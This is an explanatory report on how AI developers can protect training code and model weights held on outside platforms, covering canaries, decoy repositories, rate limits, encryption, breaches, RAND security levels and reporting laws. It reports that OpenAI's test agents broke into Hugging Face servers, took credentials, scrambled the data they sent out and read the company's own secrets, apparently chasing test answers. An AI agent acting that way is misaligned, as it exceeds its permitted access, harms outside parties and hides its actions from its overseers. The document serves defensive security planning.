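Someone who has to wake up, read the alert, rule out an employee setting up a new laptop and find the right account would be doing well to finish in fifteen minutes. The log entry also takes time to reach the company's system, so alerting a person won't save the code in a theft this fast.

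The alert can still limit further harm. That same morning, CrowdSec could have cancelled the one working credential in the stolen code. An AI developer that knows its training code has been stolen can also watch for it on criminal forums and warn anyone whose data was in the repositories.

### Blocking, rate limits and approval

Saving most of the code requires an automatic response or slower copying. An automatic block stops an account when its activity meets an alert's conditions. A rate limit caps how much anyone can copy per hour. An approval rule lets an engineer copy a few new repositories freely but requires a colleague's agreement for more.

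| Method | What a thief gets | What it costs the company |
|---|---|---|
| Block after 20 new repositories | 20 | An interruption for each false alarm |
| Limit of 10 new repositories an hour | 170 after 17 hours, if nobody notices | A slow first day with a new laptop |
| Approval for more than 20 new repositories | 20, unless he deceives a colleague | About two requests a working day |

The last figure assumes 1,000 engineers who each get a new laptop every three years, which makes about 333 requests a year, plus 150 from people who join or change teams. That is few enough for the approvers to read each request.

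There is little evidence that the platforms offer any of these as a setting. GitHub's guide for suspected data theft explains how to search for bulk cloning afterwards but doesn't mention a way to cap it. GitHub does limit API requests, but mainly to protect its servers. In 2025 the usual limit for one user was 5,000 requests an hour, and a single request could fetch a whole repository as an archive, so downloading 450 repositories would have used 9% of the hourly allowance. Hugging Face also has rate limits, but it advertises higher ones as a benefit of its paid plans. The limits for Enterprise users are six times higher, so the customers with the most valuable models are likely to have the loosest limits.

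The platforms have a commercial reason to make reading faster. After an outage in August 2026, GitHub said its next milestone was a design that allows "unlimited read operations", starting with the largest monorepos, The Indian Express reported. GitHub was talking about capacity, not security, and could still cap reads for customers who want a limit. Both companies may also block some suspicious downloads without publishing their rules, because publishing them would help thieves avoid being blocked.

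A company on an Enterprise plan can write a program that reads the log stream, applies the rule, and automatically suspends the account or revokes its credentials. In an emergency, GitHub also lets enterprise owners lock down single sign-on and delete every user's tokens and keys, but it would be foolish to let a program do that on a single alert. Suspending one account is more proportionate, but it makes sense to automate this only for the narrow rule, which raises five false alarms a year, and to question the engineer in other cases.

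A rate limit or approval step has to act before GitHub sends the files, so it needs a gateway, a server that all requests for code pass through. The company sets GitHub's address allow list to accept only the gateway, which counts how many new repositories each account has requested. When an account requests its 21st new repository, the gateway could ask the engineer to touch her hardware key instead of refusing the request. Even 250 of these checks a year, at 30 seconds each, would take about two hours. Running the gateway is a greater burden, because nobody can fetch code when it is down, and every engineer's token passes through it, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. The company also has to route hosted coding assistants through the gateway or accept that their requests bypass the limit.

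Detecting bulk copying is probably too much work for a small company. If each engineer can access only 15 repositories, a thief who steals one engineer's credentials can copy only those 15, and this limit requires no alerts, log stream or gateway.

### Canary tokens

A canary token is a fake secret that a company plants so that any use of it reveals a theft. Unlike a rule about copying, it can work after the files have left the platform, and even if the thief took them from a laptop. An Amazon cloud key is a common choice:

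1. The company creates a real key in a separate Amazon account and gives it no permissions.
2. An engineer puts the key in a private repository, in a settings file where a thief would expect to find one.
3. If a thief tries the key, Amazon refuses the request and records the time and the network address it came from.
4. A program sees the record and alerts the security team. If every repository has its own key, the alert also shows which repository leaked.

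False alarms should be rare because nobody needs the key for their work. They usually come from a curious engineer or a secret scanner that tests the keys it finds. A coding agent looking for a working credential might also try the key, but the company would probably want to know about that anyway.

Thieves do sometimes set off canaries. In April 2025, a year before the theft of its code, an attacker broke into Grafana Labs through a flawed GitHub workflow. The company later wrote that it learned of the attack when someone used one of its planted Amazon keys. The tests by Unit 42 and Clutch show that attackers quickly try keys left in public places, though a key in a private repository may reach only one thief. At LiteLLM, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon keys within hours.

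If CrowdSec's leaked credential had been a canary instead of a real one, it would have alerted the company when somebody tried it in August. That was a month before the code appeared on a forum, but nearly three months after it was copied.

These cases don't show how often canaries work, because a company may announce a theft that a canary caught but can't report one that nobody discovered. No published study appears to measure what share of thefts from private repositories trigger a canary. Criminals who collect credentials have a strong reason to test them, but a competitor or a state that wants training methods can read the code without trying any of the keys. Some scanners can also recognise keys from well-known canary services without trying them, so a company is better off creating canary keys in its own accounts.

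A decoy repository can catch thieves who never try a key. The company creates a private repository that nobody needs, gives it a believable name, and raises an alert whenever anyone clones it. If the company hides five decoys among its 450 repositories and a thief copies all 455 in random order, he reaches the first decoy at the 76th repository on average. A threshold of 20 repositories would catch him sooner, but a thief who copies only three a day never reaches that threshold, and he would reach a decoy after about 25 days on average.

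A thief who copies every repository a stolen token opens is certain to set off any decoy among them, but one who chooses repositories carefully may avoid the decoys, particularly if they show no recent work. Where engineers can open only their own team's 15 repositories, each team needs a decoy, since a thief with one engineer's token can't see other teams' repositories. The company also has to exempt its backup and search programs from the decoy alerts.

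## Breaches of the platform and connected services

Clone alerts and decoy repositories depend on the platform's log, but someone who breaks into the platform itself may be able to read files from its storage without creating a log entry. Narrow tokens don't help either, because they only limit what can be requested from the platform, and an intruder who controls its servers doesn't need to make a request.

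A company that keeps code or models on an outside platform has to trust the host's honesty and security, as well as every service the company has connected to the platform.

| What the customer trusts | How it can fail | What narrow tokens do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The host's honesty | The host reads or passes on private files against its promises | Nothing |
| The host's security | An intruder gets into the host's servers | Nothing for files stored there |
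| Each connected service | An intruder takes the tokens that the service holds | Limit the loss to what that service could open |

Break-ins are much better documented than dishonesty by the host, which is hard to detect because the host controls the records that would reveal it. GitHub and Hugging Face have strong commercial reasons to behave well, and no public case appears to show either secretly exploiting customers' private code.

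### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

OpenAI's test agents caused the July breach of Hugging Face, apparently because they expected to find the answers to a cybersecurity test there. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one, accessed production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. These details come from OpenAI's technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarises. (This Axios is a news site, unrelated to the code library.)

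Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, mentioning only some internal datasets and several credentials. Its technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. According to the report's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. The agents also read records of search queries. The company found no effect on other customer-facing models or datasets.

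Hugging Face itself depends on an outside platform, GitHub. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT company noze, the agents took over a GitHub App that could change Hugging Face's own code. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, and its published packages matched the expected fingerprints. A configuration error had made the break-in worse by giving one shared account administrator rights over several clusters.

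Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Several alerts together revealed the attack, but this took days. According to noze, several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody connected them in time or treated them as serious enough. The recovered activity began early on 9 July, partly on other companies' systems, and ended on the afternoon of 13 July. About two-thirds of it took place that weekend.

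Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and tightened the rules for what can run on its clusters. Serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. The company advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

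The agents had scrambled the data they sent out, which made it harder to identify the credentials that needed replacing. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that staff later recovered by decoding the data. A customer told soon after a breach that the affected credentials have been replaced should therefore expect more to be found.

The agents' narrow aim probably protected customers more than any setting the customers had chosen. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the agents could have reached the storage that holds private models. If they could have, an intruder looking for weights would have had enough time to download them.

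Hugging Face had suffered a smaller breach two years earlier. In May 2024 it disclosed unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for running small AI applications, and suspected that someone had read some of the secrets that customers stored there. It revoked the Hugging Face tokens among those secrets, but customers had to revoke their keys for other services themselves. Hugging Face also moved Spaces secrets to a key management service and advised users to switch to fine-grained tokens.

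### Heroku and Travis CI in 2022

A thief can also get into private repositories through a connected service without breaking into the host. In April 2022, GitHub disclosed that an attacker had stolen tokens GitHub had issued to two connected apps, one belonging to Heroku, which runs customers' programs, and the other to Travis CI, which runs build pipelines. The attacker used the tokens to download private code from dozens of organisations.

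Heroku later found that the attacker had entered one of its databases on 7 April and copied customers' GitHub tokens. GitHub noticed the attack on 12 April, when the attacker used an Amazon Web Services key to get into systems belonging to npm, which GitHub owns. GitHub believed the attacker had used a stolen token to open npm's private repositories and had found the key there.

The victims had only approved an app. They could have been breached even if their laptops were free of malware and their engineers used hardware keys for every login. Heroku revoked all its GitHub tokens, which also broke the connection for legitimate customers, and took more than a month to restore it.

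### From Fireworks AI to Cursor

In autumn 2026 an attacker moved through several companies' systems, one after another. Fireworks AI runs open models for other companies, and one of its customers was Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to a storage area where the two companies shared data.

The key gave read-only access to files containing records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, by users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode. Some of the records included working credentials. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that these credentials gave access to several outside tools that Cursor used, which exposed archived repositories, customer support data and credentials that users had sent to the support team.

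Cursor's monitoring detected unusual activity, and the company revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials. But the attacker already had another credential that could publish to Cursor's extension marketplace, as TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* explains. On 29 October he used it to offer a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. The copy was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

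| What the attacker held | What it gave him | What could have stopped him there |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's key, taken from Fireworks | Old coding sessions | Deleting the sessions once Fireworks no longer needed them |
| Credentials in the sessions | Archived repositories and support data | Removing secrets before storage, or a 90-day lifetime |
| A publishing credential | The extension marketplace | A second person's approval for each release |
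| A tampered extension | Up to 5,000 developers' machines | A 24-hour delay before installing new versions |

The lifetime would have mattered because any credential from a 2025 session was at least nine months old by the time of the theft. But the attacker may have used one from a newer session, since not all the records were from 2025.

The extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to each machine, but Cursor said a key step would have failed on most of them because it required administrator rights. The extension also sent the attacker the names of up to 40 stored secrets, though not their values, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). The article said the file was on Open VSX, a public marketplace that Cursor draws on, but Cursor later found that the attacker had altered only Cursor's own stored copy. A different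 malicious extension could have taken more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* describes a test in which researchers showed that any extension in the editor could read the keys and session tokens stored there.

Fireworks had two breaches in October. In the first, detected on 6 October, an intruder used internal credentials to read customers' stored settings. The company at first found no evidence of access to models or training data. On 24 October, an intruder entered its development systems through an outside cloud provider. Inc. Russia reported that Fireworks' statement of 9 November listed model weights and datasets among the exposed data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* instead links the exposed datasets and partly built models to the earlier breach.

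Whichever breach it was, weights leaked from a company that customers trusted to hold them. The reports don't identify the models or their owners. Many of the models were probably tuned versions of public ones, since such models are a large part of Fireworks' business.

Fireworks' customers also had to wait for reliable information. The company noticed the second intrusion on 24 October, but the software maker Notion, another customer, did not hear about unauthorised access until 2 November. At that point, Fireworks thought only artificial test data was affected. It warned on 6 November that real customer records might be involved and confirmed the list on 8 November, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. Notion had already disconnected Fireworks and deleted its files there on 3 November. It was right not to wait for confirmation, though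 deleting the files could not recover data the thief had already copied.

### Dragos's experiment with AI services

To test the trustworthiness of AI services, the security firm Dragos planted canaries in its own prompts. Between July and November 2026, a team led by its chief research officer, HD Moore, sent nearly two million prompts, each containing unique bait such as a web address or an Amazon key. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* explains that Moore sent each secret to one provider in one request, so any later use showed which route had leaked it.

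The large number of prompts made the test more sensitive. If a thief tries one stolen key in 200, a single planted key has a 0.5% chance of exposing him. If he steals 1,000 planted keys, the chance is over 99%.

Intruders broke into at least three hosting providers. In the most serious case, they stole a couple of hundred keys, tested some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. They almost certainly also copied customers' prompts that passed through the same systems. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that none of the three providers knew it had been breached until Dragos told them.

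The experiment also showed that some companies that resell access to models had kept customers' prompts, which takes only ordinary logging. Moore also traced visits to the planted web addresses to a Chinese AI laboratory. Visits followed more than half the requests sent to the laboratory's models from July to October, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or storage. A visit doesn't prove that anyone trained a model on the prompt, because the visiting program could have been checking links for abuse. But some providers must have kept prompts, since visits to certain addresses came months after the only request that contained them.

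OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts, removed three hosts after researchers found months of prompt theft. It also stopped offering 125 routes as storing no data until they pass a check, some only as a precaution, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*.

Dragos tested services that run models, so its results matter to a company whose coding assistant sends source code to such services. They don't give a breach rate for GitHub or for private repositories on Hugging Face. The true number may be higher than three, because the test would miss a thief who only reads the prompts and never touches the bait.

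A company can apply the same method to its code host. It creates one small repository for each connected app, limits access to that app and an administrator, and puts a different canary key in each repository. If someone uses the key from the build service's repository, that service is the likely source of the leak. If someone uses several keys at once, the company should suspect the host or the administrator's account.

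### Encryption with keys the host never holds

Hosts commonly encrypt their disks, which protects files if someone steals a disk but does little against an intruder in the running system, because the host has to decrypt files to serve them. At CircleCI, the intruder took encryption keys from a running program. Some cloud services let the customer manage the key, but if the host's software can still use it whenever it needs a file, an intruder may be able to do so too. If the host can display a file on its website, it has access to the unencrypted contents.

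For stronger protection, the developer encrypts the weights before uploading them:

1. The developer's computer creates a random 256-bit key and encrypts the model files with it.
2. A hardware device on the developer's network encrypts that key with a master key that never leaves the device.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted files to the host.
4. When an approved machine needs the model, it downloads the files and proves its identity to the device, which gives it the file key.
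5. The machine decrypts the weights as it loads them.

Encrypting a terabyte at 2 GB a second takes only a little over eight minutes. A thief who breaks into the host then gets data he can't use, so the encrypted files meet the rule for outside platforms.

The developer still has to guard the key, which is much easier to smuggle out than the model. Even at 0.93 Mbit/s, a 256-bit key leaves the network in less than a third of a millisecond, so an egress limit can't protect it. The hardware device must release the key only to approved machines. A thief can also store the encrypted files and hope to get the key later. Replacing the key protects new uploads but not the files already stolen.

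The host also can't preview an encrypted model, scan it for malware or run it. If the developer wants a company such as Fireworks to run the model, that company's machines need the unencrypted weights in memory. Some processors support confidential computing, which keeps memory encrypted and proves which program is running. This makes theft harder for a remote intruder, but in 2025 researchers with physical access to the machines defeated several such designs, and a dishonest host has the same access.

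Encryption suits code less well. GitHub can't search an encrypted file or usefully show changes to it for review, and a hosted coding assistant can't read it. Encryption works better for archived projects because nobody edits them. If Cursor had encrypted its archived repositories and kept the keys elsewhere, the attacker would have gained little by copying the repositories.

### Limiting connected apps

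Suppose each connected service has a 2% chance per year of a breach that exposes its customers' tokens. If the breaches are independent, a company with *n* such services has a 1 − 0.98ⁿ chance of at least one breach in a year. This is 33% for 20 services and 10% for five. The 2% is an assumption, and real breaches come in clusters. Wiz counted at least 14 affected AI developer platforms between October and early November 2026, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame a single group.

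GitHub lets an organisation's owners approve apps before they can open its private repositories. Owners should use this control and remove apps that nobody has used for a few months. An app that builds one product needs access only to that product's repository. These measures are more effective than relying on the one-hour lifetime of a GitHub App's tokens, because an intruder who steals the app's private key can keep requesting new tokens for every customer that installed it.

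Customers can also limit the harm from a breach by sharing less with the service. In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a company that measured traffic on OpenAI's website for developers. Techzine's *OpenAI sees API data breach via Mixpanel hack* lists names, email addresses and approximate locations among the exposed data, but no passwords, keys or conversations. OpenAI still stopped using Mixpanel. By contrast, OpenCode Console managed its users' keys to several AI companies. After an attack on 16 October 2026, some users reported unauthorised charges of more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026).

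Revoking a key quickly can still save a customer a lot of money after a service loses it. Wiz traced keys stolen from two companies and found that somebody tested both within 30 minutes of the theft, but heavy use began only on the fourth day in one case and after a week in the other. A customer that replaced its keys on the day of the theft would have avoided most of the bill. The delay would not have helped if the keys had given access to private code, since copying it takes minutes.

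### Is self-hosting safer?

A company can run its own code server, using GitLab or GitHub's server edition, for example. The usual argument that this is safer depends on four premises:

1. A breach of an outside host doesn't reach the company's server.
2. Attackers can't easily reach the server from the internet.
3. The company fixes flaws about as fast as a professional host would.
4. It notices an intruder at least as soon.

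The best reason to self-host is that it largely protects a company's files from a breach of GitHub, since an intruder there can't take files that were never stored there. The company still depends on its software supplier, though. After GitHub was breached, customers had to install a new key to receive updates. If the server runs on rented machines, the company must also trust the cloud provider, and Fireworks was breached through one. The benefit also disappears if the company connects its private server to the same outside apps as before.

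Hosting code on a company's own server often fails to keep intruders out. In December 2025 Wiz reported signs of compromise on more than 700 of about 1,400 internet-facing servers running Gogs, a free code-hosting program. Two months earlier Red Hat, a large software company, had confirmed that an intruder copied data from a GitLab server that its consulting business ran itself. The thieves claimed to have taken 28,000 repositories. A server that accepts connections only from the company's network avoids most attacks of this kind, and a stolen token doesn't work there from outside. A company can also block outside use of stolen tokens on GitHub with an IP allow list, without running its own server.

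A host can fix a flaw across its whole service at once, while every self-hosting company has to install the update itself. GitLab fixed a serious flaw in April 2021, but more than six months later the security firm Rapid7 estimated that about half of 60,000 internet-facing GitLab servers still lacked the fix. In the Gogs case, the attacks began before a fix existed, so administrators could only have taken their servers off the internet.

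Many self-hosted AI tools have simpler weaknesses. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* covers a campaign reported by Amazon, in which attackers' AI agents spent about a month in autumn 2026 looking for exposed installations of programs such as LiteLLM, which often hold keys to several AI services. The agents tried default administrator passwords, unfinished installations and known flaws, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. Amazon cautioned that the attackers had not necessarily broken into every target on their lists. Even so, the campaign complicates Moore's advice, after the Dragos experiment, to run models on one's own machines where possible, because doing so protects prompts from dishonest or careless hosts only if the company can secure those machines.

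Self-hosting helps with detection because the company can record every read and keep the records as long as it likes, but someone has to watch them. In March 2021 someone added malicious changes to the PHP programming language through the project's own code server. Volunteers spotted the changes within hours, and the project moved to GitHub because it considered running its own server an unnecessary risk. Large AI developers can afford better monitoring, but they are still vulnerable. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems.

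Self-hosting is therefore probably safer for a company that can keep the server off the public internet and has people to update and monitor it, including at weekends. It makes most sense for weights and for the few repositories too sensitive for an outside platform. Self-hosting weights also makes an egress limit workable again. A ten-person company with no security staff is usually better off leaving its ordinary code on GitHub, with few connected apps and narrow access.

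## Developers' duties and the cost to research speed

The protection a developer needs, on its own servers or anyone else's, depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. Several AI developers now describe this using the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* by the US research organisation RAND (2024). Each level is meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before.

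| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but much more access |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
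| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL2 requires a developer to keep weights only on servers, never on laptops. SL3 adds approval by more than one person and software that lets staff use the weights without copying them freely. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave, and at SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024 and expected it to require help from national security agencies.

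RAND's experts largely agreed about security levels SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some insisted that weights can be secure only if access is limited to a few dozen people, while others called this restriction unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limits on output rates, the kind of control Anthropic singles out. Some thought these limits extremely useful and inexpensive, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to ordinary use.

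In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights, the speaker said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, which would fail even SL2, one of the lower levels. More than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, are already drafting a standard for SL5, the top level, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Nevo, one of the researchers who wrote RAND's report, proposes a national programme to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

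### Which level a stolen credential tests

Stolen employee credentials test whether a developer meets RAND's SL3, which covers insiders, unlike SL2. RAND points out that measures against insiders also work against outsiders who pose as them or take over their devices, such as a thief with an engineer's session cookie.

An attacker with a stolen credential may not have the skills or money of an SL3 attacker. In a later RAND study, experts judged that even amateurs can exploit exposed credentials, so someone with a budget of $1,000 can gain an insider's access. A developer that expects only unskilled attackers therefore still needs SL3 measures wherever a single credential gives access to something valuable.

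A developer might also reach SL3 for the weights on its own servers but remain far below that level on GitHub. RAND's 2024 security levels do not cover source code.

### A separate scale for unpublished methods

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., July 2026) fills part of this gap. It sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. The levels use the same five classes of attacker. A developer can choose a different level for its methods than for its weights.

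Methods are harder to contain because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways to steal them and consulted 20 experts, who worried most about people, including employees who reveal too much in conversation. The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing secrets among groups so that few people know all of them.

| Level | Examples of what it adds |
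|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders on important devices |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with the teams that need it |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments that the login system enforces, checks on outside packages, no personal devices for research |
| ISL4 | No AI coding assistants that run elsewhere, two-person access to the most sensitive methods, remote work only from approved places |
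| ISL5 | No remote work on these methods, travel restrictions, housing on site |

A monorepo that every engineer can read doesn't fit well even with ISL2. Under ISL4, developers could no longer connect an outside company's coding assistant to private research code. RAND thinks developers can start on the first three levels now, although ISL3 noticeably constrains daily work. The top two levels would change how a research company operates, and some of their measures take years to prepare.

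### What the developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have published frameworks that link security to how dangerous a model could be. They revise these documents often, so the table gives dates.

| Developer and framework | Promise about weights | Promise about code and methods |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Collect and check logs of all critical development work |
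| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meet its "High" security standard for models with High capability | General controls on access, software development and suppliers |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Controls roughly at SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities | No separate level |
| Meta, February 2025 | Restrict access to high-risk models and protect them from theft | No separate level |

None of the four sets a separate standard for unpublished methods. A control on employee logins protects code as well as weights, but a developer could keep these promises about weights while leaving a research repository open to all its engineers. An older post, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, also called for protecting "the research that feeds into" advanced models.

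Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to compare with RAND's because it names a security level for each dangerous ability. For example, it recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could substantially help an amateur build a weapon of mass destruction, and roughly SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of a team of AI researchers. Meta's framework is looser. It promises to protect models in its most dangerous category from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which lets Meta decide what cost is too high.

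Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once models reach certain abilities, such as replacing the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, or automating AI research. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach SL4 if its rivals don't. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. Some of its commitments apply only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

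This is a weaker promise than before. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place. However, Anthropic did not lower its existing protections.

To prevent opportunistic theft of weights, Anthropic recommends in the policy that developers centrally control third-party applications and software updates. A developer that follows this advice would itself approve apps connected to outside platforms and delay new package versions. Both measures would also protect code.

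### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to protect them and to report serious incidents. The EU's July 2025 code of practice describes one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

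Companies that sign the code promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for their models and their physical infrastructure". Each must state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and outside groups that are not states. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version lets each company choose its own security goal. The detailed measures include multifactor login and limits on account sharing, which help protect training code, but the strictest measures concern unreleased weights. The Act's introductory text goes further by mentioning "securing model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". That passage helps interpret the law but does not create a duty by itself.

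California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework. The framework must cover how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", but training code isn't among the required topics. Anthropic says its framework covers how it protects weights and responds to incidents.

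SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Theft of model weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A thief could therefore copy an entire unreleased model without triggering this duty if nobody had yet been harmed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that lawmakers passed in June 2025 covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights", if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, lawmakers agreed to amendments that bring it close to California's law but give developers only 72 hours to report an incident. If New York applies California's definition of an incident, its law will also not cover thefts that have not yet hurt anyone.

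None of these laws makes an exception for files on another company's servers. What matters is what the thief took and what happened next.

| What a thief copies from an outside platform | Report under SB 53? | Report under the EU code? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights, with no injury so far | No | Yes, if the breach is serious, with a first report within five days |
| Unreleased weights whose misuse injures someone | Yes | Yes |
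| Training code or unpublished methods only | No | Probably not, unless regulators consider it a serious breach related to the model |

The EU code mentions "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. It doesn't mention the theft of training code, so a developer could argue that it doesn't have to report such a theft.

Securities rules cover some incidents that privacy laws, which cover cases like Meta's, do not. A 2023 US rule requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. A theft of valuable training code could qualify, but the company itself first judges whether it is material. The rule would also apply to OpenAI and Anthropic if they sell shares to the public as planned.

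Anthropic (2026) has proposed a broader reporting rule for weights. Its June policy paper counts any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights out of the developer's control as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. This would fix the clearest flaw in SB 53, because a regulator can do more if it is warned as soon as a dangerous model is stolen than if it receives a report after the first injury.

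### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI employees had been complaining about security since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter described the complaints in a Reuters report that The Indian Express carried in November 2026. Employees had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

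Their main complaint was that access was too broad. Anyone with access to OpenAI's monorepo could see technical details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The monorepo's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much code. Three people added that researchers often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes for testing new models, and that these changes were not always checked for security problems.

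Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Outside researchers also told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports of flaws, some of which could have exposed its internal code.

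OpenAI replied to Reuters that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither model weights nor critical details of its models. That seems to contradict the people who told the *Wall Street Journal* that the monorepo holds the company's algorithmic secrets. OpenAI may have moved some projects out, or the two sides may disagree about which details are critical. One of Reuters' sources agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work.

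In August, OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. OpenAI's president has given the same proportion. But that figure doesn't show how many engineers moved, how long they will stay, or whether they are reducing access to code or fixing something else.

On 3 November OpenAI announced more internal security work and higher rewards for outsiders who report flaws. It now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional finding, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). That is about 26 times what OpenAI paid the researchers who reached its monorepo in July.

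Unnamed employees may have grievances, and people who thought security was adequate had less reason to call a reporter. Still, the July intrusion showed that one employee's account could give access to the monorepo, much as the staff had warned. OpenAI also probably would not have moved so many engineers if its leaders had thought the existing protections were good enough.

### The argument for speed

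Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. He was describing their incentives and included protection against hostile states in what they would give up. The reasoning behind this position has four premises:

1. Researchers work faster when they can read most of the company's code.
2. Security controls would slow them down considerably.
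3. Rivals won't accept the same delay.
4. Falling behind would cost the developer more than a theft.

Wide access to code plausibly speeds up work, because an engineer who can see how another team solved a problem doesn't need to solve it again. Coding agents benefit from wide access too. But the benefit probably differs a lot between projects, since someone who works on the billing system rarely needs the newest training method.

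Whether the second premise is true depends on the control. Promptly removing departed employees' access or limiting a build token takes almost none of researchers' time. Even making all 500 engineers in the earlier example log in every hour would take less than 1% of their working time, not counting the interruptions. Formal compartments slow research more because they can prevent two teams from discovering that their ideas fit together. Bans on remote work and travel might also drive researchers to a competitor.

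The third premise explains why companies find it hard to act alone. Each might prefer everyone to have strong security rather than no one, yet still fear being the only one to slow down. Laws and mutual commitments can reduce this problem by slowing all of them down. They work less well if an important rival is in a country that doesn't take part.

The fourth premise leaves out the delay that a breach can cause. A developer that skips security work to save a few hours a week can lose weeks to a breach. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some model work and postponed its Astra model after its agents attacked Hugging Face. SAP reportedly stopped automated development after intruders got into its GitHub environment.

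### The argument that theft erases the lead

Those who favour tighter security argue that speed is worth little if someone else can copy the result. Their case also has four premises:

1. Much of a developer's lead consists of methods that a thief can copy.
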